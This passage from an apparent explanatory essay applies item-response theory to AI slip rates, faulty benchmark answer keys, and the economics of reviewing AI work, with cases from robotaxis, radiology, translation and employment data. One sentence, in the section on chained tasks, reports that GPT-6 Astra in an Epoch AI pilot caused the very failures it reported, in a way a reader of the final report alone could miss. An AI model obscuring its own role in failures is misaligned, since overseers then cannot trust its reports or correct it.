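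With more questions, the assumption about slips can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the model fails three of 100 equally easy questions. If d = 1, the result favours the weaker model by about 6 to 1, because the stronger one would be expected to fail fewer than one. If d = 0.98, the result favours the stronger model by nearly 4 to 1, because the weaker one would be expected to fail six or seven.

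The two-step process explains the reversal. With d = 0.98, when the stronger model fails one of these questions, there is a 75 percent chance that it could solve the question but slipped, compared with 29 percent for the weaker model.

A single miscounted row of mugs can't show how often able models make such mistakes. A sceptic who infers low ability from it is assuming that able models hardly ever slip, while an optimist who dismisses it is assuming that such slips are fairly common.

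### Measuring the slip rate

The slip rate, 1 − d, is separate from ability and can matter as much at work. Suppose a job consists of 950 easy tasks, whose difficulty is 5 units below the model's ability, and 50 hard ones, whose difficulty equals its ability. The model starts with a slip rate of 2 percent, a = 1 and c = 0.

| | Failures on 950 easy tasks | Failures on 50 hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
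| Starting point | 25 | 26 | 51 |
| Ability rises by 2 units | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Slip rate falls to 0.1% | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Both | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A large gain in ability eliminates nearly all failures on the hard tasks but leaves most of the failures on easy ones. A forecaster who tracked only ability scores could not tell the second row from the fourth.

Even the four-parameter formula doesn't give the slip rate of a particular model, which is what an employer wants, because its upper limit, d, is usually set for each question and shared by all models. If a new model slips less often on every question, the software will record the improvement as higher ability. Researchers could give each model its own upper limit instead, but they would need many more easy questions than an efficient ability test includes.

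The number of questions follows from simple arithmetic. If a model fails 0.1 percent of the time, its chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Its slip rate must then be below that too, since every slip is a failure. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total for the same confidence.

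The trials must be independent, and repeated attempts at one question may not be. If a model always gives the same result on a question, asking 750 questions four times each amounts to 750 trials, and a run with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this case because it mostly repeats its mistakes. A tester would need about 3,000 different questions, all drawn from the kind of work the employer has in mind.

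Some methods of measuring carelessness would miss such a model's mistakes almost entirely. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) describes an educational assessment that sometimes happened to ask a person the same question twice. The researchers estimated the rate of careless errors from pairs in which the person got at least one answer right. If people slip independently 2 percent of the time, about 4 percent of those pairs should contain a wrong answer. This method works well for intermittent failures, but it leaves out any pair in which a model gets both answers wrong, even if most people find the question trivial.

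### When the answer key is wrong

A low upper asymptote can also mean that able models are right and the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to look for errors in seven published tests. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions on mathematics, science and judging which of several responses is best. In one case, the official best response included the claim that Japanese women are expected to lead business meetings, while the rejected one gave sensible advice about hierarchy and punctuality.

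The researchers first estimated each model's ability, then fitted every question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the fit with d = 0 is better, stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. This was true of 874 questions, and 81 percent of those had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the other questions. Looking for low values of d was less accurate. Among the 200 questions each method ranked most suspicious, not counting those without a clear best answer, 95 percent had wrong keys for the researchers' method and 87 percent for the simpler one.

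The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label answer keys as wrong, based on assessments from several strong models, and didn't have people check all the questions. A mistake that strong models share could therefore make a correct key look wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but strong models could still share mistakes.

Wrong answer keys make small slip rates impossible to measure. If 1 percent of the keys are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 1 percent of the time, which is ten times the 0.1 percent upper limit that 3,000 trials without a failure could establish. The problem is much more common in some tests than in others. Land and Bikel flagged under 1 percent of the questions in the two mathematics tests but 32 percent in one set of questions about chat responses.

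The method can also flag good questions. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the pattern looks like the result of a wrong answer key. The altered riddles may be an example, since models that had memorised the originals better were more likely to get the altered versions wrong. A tester who deleted every flagged question without reading it might delete the best evidence of failures on unusual variants. Land and Bikel recommend using the flags only to decide which questions to review.

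Before fitting, 1,685 questions were also removed because every model except the specialised ones that score other models' responses had given the same answer. That answer was usually correct. Such questions can't help rank models, but leaving them out of a study of slips would make failures look more common than they are.

A model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have learned the test instead of the skill. Skywork-Reward V2, one of the specialised scoring models, gave the official answer on 78 percent of the questions with suspected wrong keys, while similar models averaged 38 percent. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Testers could use the same check when they suspect that a developer has patched publicised mistakes.

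### Models that find different questions easy

A single ability score also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, dropped this assumption. Their latent space item-response model, or LSIRM, places models and questions on a two-dimensional map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows:

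logit(P) = θ + β − distance.

Here β is how easy the question is, so it is the Rasch difficulty with the sign reversed. As before, logit(P) is the natural logarithm of the odds. Two models with the same θ can succeed on different questions because each does better on the questions near it.

Researchers fitted an item-response model to results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small Phi model answered 3,253 questions correctly and a much larger DeepSeek model answered 3,239, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. Phi got 92 percent of the questions about the order of adjectives right and DeepSeek 56 percent. On geometric shapes, Phi got 22 percent and DeepSeek 56 percent. A company that compared only total scores would think the two models were interchangeable.

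Even two identical models would disagree on some questions by chance, so the 2,158 disagreements don't prove that the models have different strengths. The researchers' predictions of answers they had held back are better evidence. In a group of 100 models, adding the map reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.112 to 0.105, after accounting for each model's results on each task and type of answer. This real but small improvement suggests that a general score plus a score for each task would capture most of what a forecaster needs.

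A model's success or failure on an easy question can have little to do with its ability, because it may come from a habit of giving the same answer. On a set of yes-or-no puzzles, a model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No", as a model that always said "Yes" would. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their total scores were nearly equal, and neither score shows any ability to solve the puzzles. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of such answer patterns from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. These are mostly older open models, and today's leading models are unlikely to answer "Yes" to everything.

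If different questions are easy for different models, using human ratings of difficulty is even riskier. Suppose those ratings put the mug question 5 units below a strong model's ability, so the model should fail it about once in 150 attempts. A forecaster who saw a failure would conclude that the model was much weaker than it seemed. But if the question's difficulty for models equals that model's ability, the model had a 50% chance of failing, and the failure is weak evidence about anything else. This is a realistic worry because opposite types of question were hard for people and models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

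Item-response models also usually assume that once ability is known, success on one question provides no information about success on another. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), this assumption can fail if both questions depend on something besides ability, even for language models that remember nothing between questions. For example, poor vision might cause a model to miscount both mugs and pencils. Under the earlier assumptions with d = 1, a forecaster who treated these as two independent failures would favour the weaker model by about 50 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. It might be better to conclude that the model is able but has poor vision.

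### From difficulty to hours of work

Ability has no natural unit, so a forecaster has to relate it to something outside the test before using it to describe work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) relates it to human completion time. The paper fits the two-parameter model to results from METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then compares the estimated difficulties with how long people took on METR's tasks. Difficulty explains 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and people needed about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty.

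This result shows that people and models broadly agree on difficulty when tasks range from single computer actions to research engineering. They could still disagree greatly about tasks that all look easy. The result also may not hold for office work in general, since the MIT study found a much flatter relationship between task length and success.

Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the conversion to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Difficulty explained only 45 percent of the variation, although 92 percent of estimates were within a factor of two. They included only challenges that at least one model had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that every model fails.

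The best models of 2025 had a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take people about two hours, and this length was doubling roughly every six months. Liu and colleagues estimated that trend without using human times for most of the tasks, so their estimate is a useful check on METR's own figures. But a 50 percent success rate is a low standard, and their method discards evidence about higher ones. METR had run models several times on each task, and Liu and colleagues recorded a success if at least half of the runs succeeded, so an agent that failed four runs in ten got the same mark as one that never failed.

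The two-parameter model also sets no limit below 100 percent on the success rate, so it implies that any AI system becomes almost perfect on short enough tasks. With a = 1, a system that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of just under three minutes, and 99.9 percent of the time on tasks of 26 seconds. But a system that slips 2 percent of the time regardless of task length won't reach 99 percent on any task.

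Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used average scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test, which is useful because most benchmarks soon become too easy.

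Capability had an R² of 0.85 with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. But the formula would give the earlier models A and B the same capability, because it uses only average scores and doesn't account for how consistent a model is.

Ho and colleagues also made a forecast. The leading models had gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and the researchers extended this line for three years, to October 2028. By then, they estimated, AI would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 17 weeks (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Their formula puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, and a gain of 1.65 units multiplies it by

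e^(3.69 × 1.65) ≈ 440.

The forecast therefore depends on the link between capability and task length holding for tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-5 could do. The researchers call the forecast naive and say that a similar one made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards. They also acknowledge that benchmarks cover only part of economically important work. The trend is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, but a weak prediction of which jobs will disappear by 2028, even if the 17-week figure turns out to be right.

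### Predicting success on new questions

Most item-response models can't predict whether an AI model will answer a new question correctly, because they need other AI models' answers to estimate the question's difficulty. Fitting one to the mug question doesn't give the probability that an AI model will handle tomorrow's insurance claim correctly. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rating what each question demands before any AI model answers it.

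The researchers wrote 18 scales, from 0 to 5 and above, to rate questions on demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences. One scale rates how unusual the question is. GPT-4o applied these scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a group of five people. For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a program to predict the model's success on a question from these ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer.

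The predictions were judged by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

| Questions to predict | Average AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
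| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

These are good results, especially the small gaps in the last column. An employer could use such predictions to estimate how many of 1,000 requests a model will get right, provided the requests resemble the benchmarks. The predictions are less useful for finding which requests it will get wrong. Suppose the predicted scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, an employer who wanted to catch 90 percent of the failures would also have to check 63 percent of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.84, that share would be 45 percent.

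In *ADeLe*, a web page about the study, Microsoft reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. The study's 2025 preprint instead gives an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88 percent of the predictions were right. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models and by at most 0.06 for the others. The drop for reasoning models is discouraging for forecasters because today's leading models are all reasoning models.

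The ability scores in this study also mark the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning has even odds on questions with a demand of 4, but the score doesn't show how often it fails when the demand is 1. The success predictions come closer to measuring rare-case failures because they cover easy questions and take unusualness into account. But the most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the questions were all text, so the study can't show how well the method would predict current models' mistakes with pictures.

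### What a forecast of displacement would still need

The next step would be to fit an item-response model to employment. A search of arXiv found no study that does this, though one could exist elsewhere. The closest work estimates exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews such measures, which researchers have built from expert opinion, patents and the judgements of language models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also uses language models to measure exposure, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) examines how disagreement among them affects labour-market estimates. Such studies use language models to rate occupations, whereas an item-response study would record which tasks the models themselves failed.

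Such a study would need tasks sampled from jobs in proportion to how often they come up. Benchmark designers instead look for questions that separate strong models from weak ones. An office may need the same easy task done 900 times a week. A test that includes the task once, or drops it because every model succeeds, can't show how much trouble occasional failures would cause. The scales built by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues are a possible starting point, because they build on a set of capabilities that researchers had already used to describe tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases. A language model could rate a sample of a clerk's real tasks on these scales fairly cheaply, but someone would still have to run the AI systems on some of those tasks to check the predictions.

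The study would also need an outcome to calibrate against. BRIDGE uses human time, the Rosetta Stone paper uses METR's time horizons, and General Scales uses correct answers. None of these measures whether an employer used the work without having a person edit it, or then paid for fewer hours of labour. Employment data would be hard to interpret because AI ability has risen almost every year, so any employment trend over the same years would be correlated with it, whether or not AI was the cause. Researchers would have to compare occupations in which predicted success rose by different amounts, and check that those occupations hadn't already been growing or shrinking at different rates.

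Finally, the formula has no terms for prices, laws or customers, so it can't predict adoption. It might give a model the same 97 percent chance of handling a refund correctly as of checking a prescription correctly. Yet a shop might hand over its refunds within a month, while a pharmacy might not be able to hand over its prescription checks at all. To turn P into a number of jobs, a forecaster needs a second model, fitted to what employers have done, that relates success rates, slip rates and the cost of checking to the share of employers who let the AI do the task.

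## When an occasional error keeps a person in the job

An occasional error keeps a person in a job when employing that person costs less than accepting the errors or catching them some other way. That comparison depends on how much each error costs and how easy it is to catch, as well as on the error rate.

### One error rate, three outcomes

Suppose a person does a task for $20 of labour and gets it wrong 0.2 percent of the time. An AI system does it for almost nothing but gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. The employer can use the person, the AI alone, or the AI with a person reviewing its work. Each option has an expected cost per task of

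labour + (share of tasks with an uncaught error) × (cost of an error).

In the first two columns of this table, a review costs $4 and catches 90 percent of the errors. In the last column, it costs $15 and catches 50 percent.

| | Error costs $100 | Error costs $10,000, easy to catch | Error costs $10,000, hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $20.20 | **$40** | **$40** |
| AI alone | $1 | $100 | $100 |
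| AI with review | $4.10 | $14 | $65 |

The AI alone is cheapest in the first column, the reviewed AI in the second and the person in the third. In the second column, two reviewers replace ten workers if $4 buys a fifth as much labour as $20. So a forecaster who knows only that the AI fails 1 percent of the time can't tell whether the employer will keep none of the workers, a fifth of them or all of them.

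Using the AI alone saves $20 per task and adds 0.8 errors per 100 tasks, so it is cheaper than keeping the person if an error costs less than $2,500 (20/0.008). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost and measures it in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

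The AI can take the job while still making more errors than the person. In the third column, the AI working alone beats the person once its error rate falls below 0.4 percent, which is twice the person's rate.

The table leaves out the cost of fixing errors a reviewer finds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes it by having the worker redo the task. Redoing the task would add only 18 cents in the second column, but it would add $5.40 if the AI failed 30 percent of the time.

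It also leaves out the cost of making the AI accurate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so a company often does best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. For the 420 visual tasks they studied, if each company paid for its own system, it would be worth automating about 11 percent of the labour cost, mostly through partial automation. If all companies shared one service, that percentage would rise sharply, and adopters would typically automate most of the task. Companies that rent a general-purpose language model already share much of its development cost, so the case for lasting partial automation is weaker for them.

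### How much checking is worth paying for

A reviewer can also choose how long to check. Lijo assumes that if a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate is above

κ / (c − R),

where c is the cost in minutes of an error that gets through and R is the time it takes to fix one that the reviewer catches. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes and missing it costs ten hours, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 percent.

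When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. This is about 12 minutes per draft if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts end up with an uncaught error, because the reviewer uses the AI's greater accuracy to work faster by checking less. Below the threshold, the employer does best without a reviewer, even though the AI still makes mistakes.

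However, the employer has to know that the error rate is low enough to do without a reviewer. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error cost 100 times as much, they would have to check about 36,000. When errors are expensive, employers therefore keep reviewers partly because it takes so long to show that they aren't needed.

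Reviewers may also trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking financial briefs. When the instructions gave a tenth of the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Human reviewers might react differently.

People also have trouble catching rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that the rarer something was, the more often people looking for it missed it. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10 percent of the items. Combining several people's judgements didn't help there, because most of them made the same mistake.

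A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors that occur once in 100 tasks may therefore be unusual. If the $4 review in the second column caught only half of them, the reviewed AI would cost $54 per task, more than the person's $40, and the person would keep the job.

Employers can check less of an AI system's work if they know which cases to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

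### Why partial automation can raise demand for a worker

The share of a job that AI can do depends on whether researchers count tasks or the time spent on them. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method rated 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks as exposed to AI. By their estimate, those tasks take up only 16 percent of the therapist's working time.

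Even the share of time can mislead if the tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the rest. The name refers to the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

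The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the formula. With n tasks, of which AI does k at quality θ, output is

θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k),

where h is the worker's total time and a is the quality the worker produces per hour spent on a task. Suppose there are five tasks and the worker starts with a quality of 1 on each.

| Tasks automated | Output if AI quality is 1 | Output if AI quality is 0.8 |
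|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.05 |
| 5 (no worker) | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In the last column, the AI is worse than the worker at every task, yet automating any one to four of the tasks raises output. The worker becomes more valuable and may earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that simply add up exposed tasks overstate displacement.

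The size of this effect depends on assuming that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. That may be reasonable for a consultant's advice, but not for avoiding errors. A worker who gets each of five steps right 99 percent of the time already completes 95 percent of jobs without a mistake, so extra time can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Automation would mainly let this worker finish more jobs, and employment would depend on whether customers wanted more of them.

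Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If prices fall in line with the labour each unit needs, the number of workers changes by a factor of

(growth in output per worker)^(elasticity − 1).

If output per worker doubles, an elasticity of 1.5 means 41 percent more workers and an elasticity of 0.5 means 29 percent fewer.

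The number of tasks in a job also matters. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. A company has much more reason to pay this for the last task people still do than for one of 20, because only automating the last one lets it do without the worker. Imas therefore worries more about America's roughly three million truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants. One reader commented that, under such a model, office workers will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". A rare-case failure in the last task could protect a job for years, but that task is also the one a company would pay most to automate.

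### When one reviewer replaces several workers

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less comforting result for cases where AI does several steps in a row. A data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, then check only the report. A company could therefore replace the people who did the separate steps with one reviewer, who may need less skill than they did.

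Suppose that AI does a task with five steps. Its attempts are free, and each check costs $4 and finds every error. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, checking every step and repeating the failures costs an average of $20.41, while checking only the final result and starting again if it is wrong costs an average of $4.43. If each step succeeds only 60 percent of the time, checking every step is cheaper, at $33 instead of $51. The two methods cost the same when each step succeeds about 67 percent of the time.

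For the same reason, a company may give AI a step that a person does better. Giving that step to the person interrupts the chain and adds another check, which may cost more than the AI's extra errors. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI does are next to one another more often than they would be by chance, and that companies use AI less where the steps it can do are scattered through the workflow. These are correlations, and the researchers used a language model to order some of the tasks, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented.

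The savings shrink if a longer chain makes the final check harder. For example, someone who read only the final report of Epoch AI's pilot experiment could easily have missed that GPT-6 Astra had itself caused the failures it reported.

Chains also make the effects of better AI uneven. An improvement may change little until it makes a longer chain worthwhile, and then the company reorganises several jobs at once.

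### Whether new work can outpace automation

People might keep working because they move on to new tasks that AI can't yet do. *Long Tails, Automation and Labor* (Kausik, 2023) models this as a race. It ranks all the tasks in the economy by how much output they account for and assumes that machines do the most common ones. Its long tail consists of niche goods and services, such as unusual cars, rather than rare errors.

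If a is the share of tasks that machines do, it changes at the rate

da/dt = σ − δa,

where σ is the speed of automation and δ is the speed at which new niche tasks push old ones out. The share settles at σ/δ, where the two balance. Kausik assumes that the most common share r of tasks produces r^n of output, so labour's share of output ends up at 1 − (σ/δ)^n.

Fitting the model to American wages from 1948 to 2021 gives a final labour share of about 37 percent, while using a second measure of labour's share gives about 19 percent. (The paper prints n as 0.0868 for the first, which would give 5 percent. The 37 percent requires 0.868, so the printed value is probably a misprint.) These estimates are too far apart for us to learn much about where labour's share will end up. Labour's share also adjusts slowly, closing half the remaining gap in about 55 years on the first estimate and 32 on the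 second.

Kausik holds σ/δ constant and no greater than 1, which is the largest problem for a forecast about AI. If AI speeds up automation more than it speeds up the creation of new tasks, the ratio rises. If the ratio reaches 1, labour's share falls towards zero, and past data can't rule this out.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the opposite prediction under different assumptions. It finds that when tasks can't easily substitute for one another, the economy eventually automates all of them, however little data some start with. The tasks with little data become bottlenecks, so investment flows towards them. This is a useful objection to the idea that rare tasks are safe because AI has few examples to learn from, though full automation could take a long time.

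### Driving

Driving was the original example of a job that people would keep because of rare cases, since a car that is safe on 99 percent of trips still needs someone watching the road. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts its fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas.

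Waymo's remote staff in California still helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. These cars need help more often than the imaginary car that fails on one trip in 100, but they have no driver because they can usually stop and wait for advice, whereas the imaginary car needed someone to prevent a crash.

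That comes to an average of about 73 stops an hour across the state. Even if each took five minutes, only about six people would be busy at a time. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). That would be roughly one agent for every 60 cars in October's fleet, though Waymo had probably hired more agents by then.

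*Value of the Long Tail* expresses doubt that one person could oversee many cars, because a car about to crash needs an immediate response. Waymo's cars instead ask remote workers for help. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, these workers don't watch cars for signs of trouble, and the car can reject their suggestions.

This arrangement can also fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene.

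Unusual situations still limit where the cars can go. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and one tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Marcus's outlier argument predicts this kind of failure. The cars are off the freeways for now, but they still work on other streets.

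Regulators and passengers may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a driver's. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that a robotaxi has to be "magnitudes safer". Unlike one driver's mistake, a single software fault can also ground a whole fleet. The cost model should therefore assign a higher cost to a machine's error than to the same error by a person.

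*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis of data from the company Gridwise, which found that drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with Waymo displacing drivers, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate Waymo's effect from other changes in demand for rides.

### Radiology

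In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. Instead, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the next decade, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports official projections that radiology employment will grow by another 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

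Rare cases explain some of this. In a blog post, Gans points out that most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, and that many conditions have too few well-labelled images to train on. A radiologist told Smithsonian Magazine in *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people wouldn't. But people also make errors on an estimated 3 to 5 percent of diagnostic images.

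Several other causes would have protected radiologists from a much better AI:

- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.
- **Liability.** It is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that AI missed. Insurers also worry that one faulty system could harm many patients.
- **Other duties.** Reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Gans.
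- **Demand.** Caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans faster and cheaper.

If AI had taken over all the reading and the other work had grown in line with caseloads, radiologists would have needed only about 83 percent of their former hours (0.67 × 1.25), despite the growth in demand.

Radiology is only weak evidence that AI's errors will protect most office workers' jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job seemed clearly at risk, so its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. But the payment rule protects radiologists, and most office workers have no law requiring someone to pay for their signature.

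### Translation and customer service

The cost model predicts that translators will lose work on hotel reviews sooner than on contracts or medicine leaflets, where one wrong word can do serious harm. Checking a translation takes less time than writing one, so even contracts and leaflets could need fewer translators. But the checker must know both languages, and a customer who doesn't may be unable to spot an error.

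Evidence from freelance work suggests some displacement. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a study of Upwork freelancers that found 2 percent fewer orders and 5 percent lower pay in the most affected occupations after ChatGPT appeared. The figures combine several occupations, so they don't show how translators fared or whether clients reserved the expensive documents for people. Freelancers are also easy to drop, since a client can stop placing orders.

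Many errors in customer service do little harm, and customers check the answers without being paid, by complaining when one is wrong. That should make the work easy to automate. The exception is an error the customer can't see, such as a shop's AI assistant giving the wrong deadline for a return.

Klarna's experience fits this prediction only partly, since the company started recruiting again after handing work to its AI assistant. The new staff's duties would help show whether occasional errors were the reason. If so, the staff should mainly handle disputes and unusual requests. If the service was generally poor, they would handle ordinary requests too.

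### What employment data can rule out

Most studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI have found no clear fall in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) ask how large a fall these studies could have missed.

American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Meng and Chen consider an extreme case in which employers use all of the saved time to reduce employment. They calculate the percentage by which employment would fall for each percentage point of working time spent using AI, then compare it with the largest fall compatible with the survey data.

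| Comparison re-estimated | Fall if all saved time became lost employment | Largest fall compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Chandar | 0.35 | 0.45 |

In both rows, the largest fall in employment compatible with the results is greater than the fall that would have occurred if employers had turned every saved hour into lost employment. The studies might have found no effect even in that extreme case, so their null results are poor evidence that errors, or anything else, have kept people in their jobs.

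Multiplying the last column by the share of hours spent using AI gives a maximum fall in employment of about 2 to 3 percent. This calculation relies on Meng and Chen's assumptions, including that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation. They also chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

The strongest signs of displacement involve young workers. According to Meng and Chen, an August 2026 revision of a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen finds a 19 percent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A study by Tucker finds a 12.4 percent decline for those aged 22 to 24. Another, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, finds that companies using AI slowed junior hiring.

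AI may not have caused all of this. Part of the 19 percent gap predates generative AI, and the gap shrinks when researchers account for education. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the 12.4 percent decline to monetary policy. Similar declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, the decline was no greater in workplaces that encouraged the use of AI, and Baird and colleagues link AI to more entry-level hiring.

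If AI is responsible, the cost model suggests that junior workers would be affected first partly because a senior colleague often checks their work already. Suppose this check costs $4 and catches 90 percent of errors, and each missed error costs $10,000. A junior worker then costs $26 per task, including the check and the missed errors, while AI with the same check costs $14. The AI makes five times as many mistakes, but the company already employs the person who catches most of them. Schaal instead suggests that experienced workers have practical knowledge that AI lacks because nobody has written it down. Comparing junior staff whose work is checked with those who work unsupervised would help to separate the two explanations.
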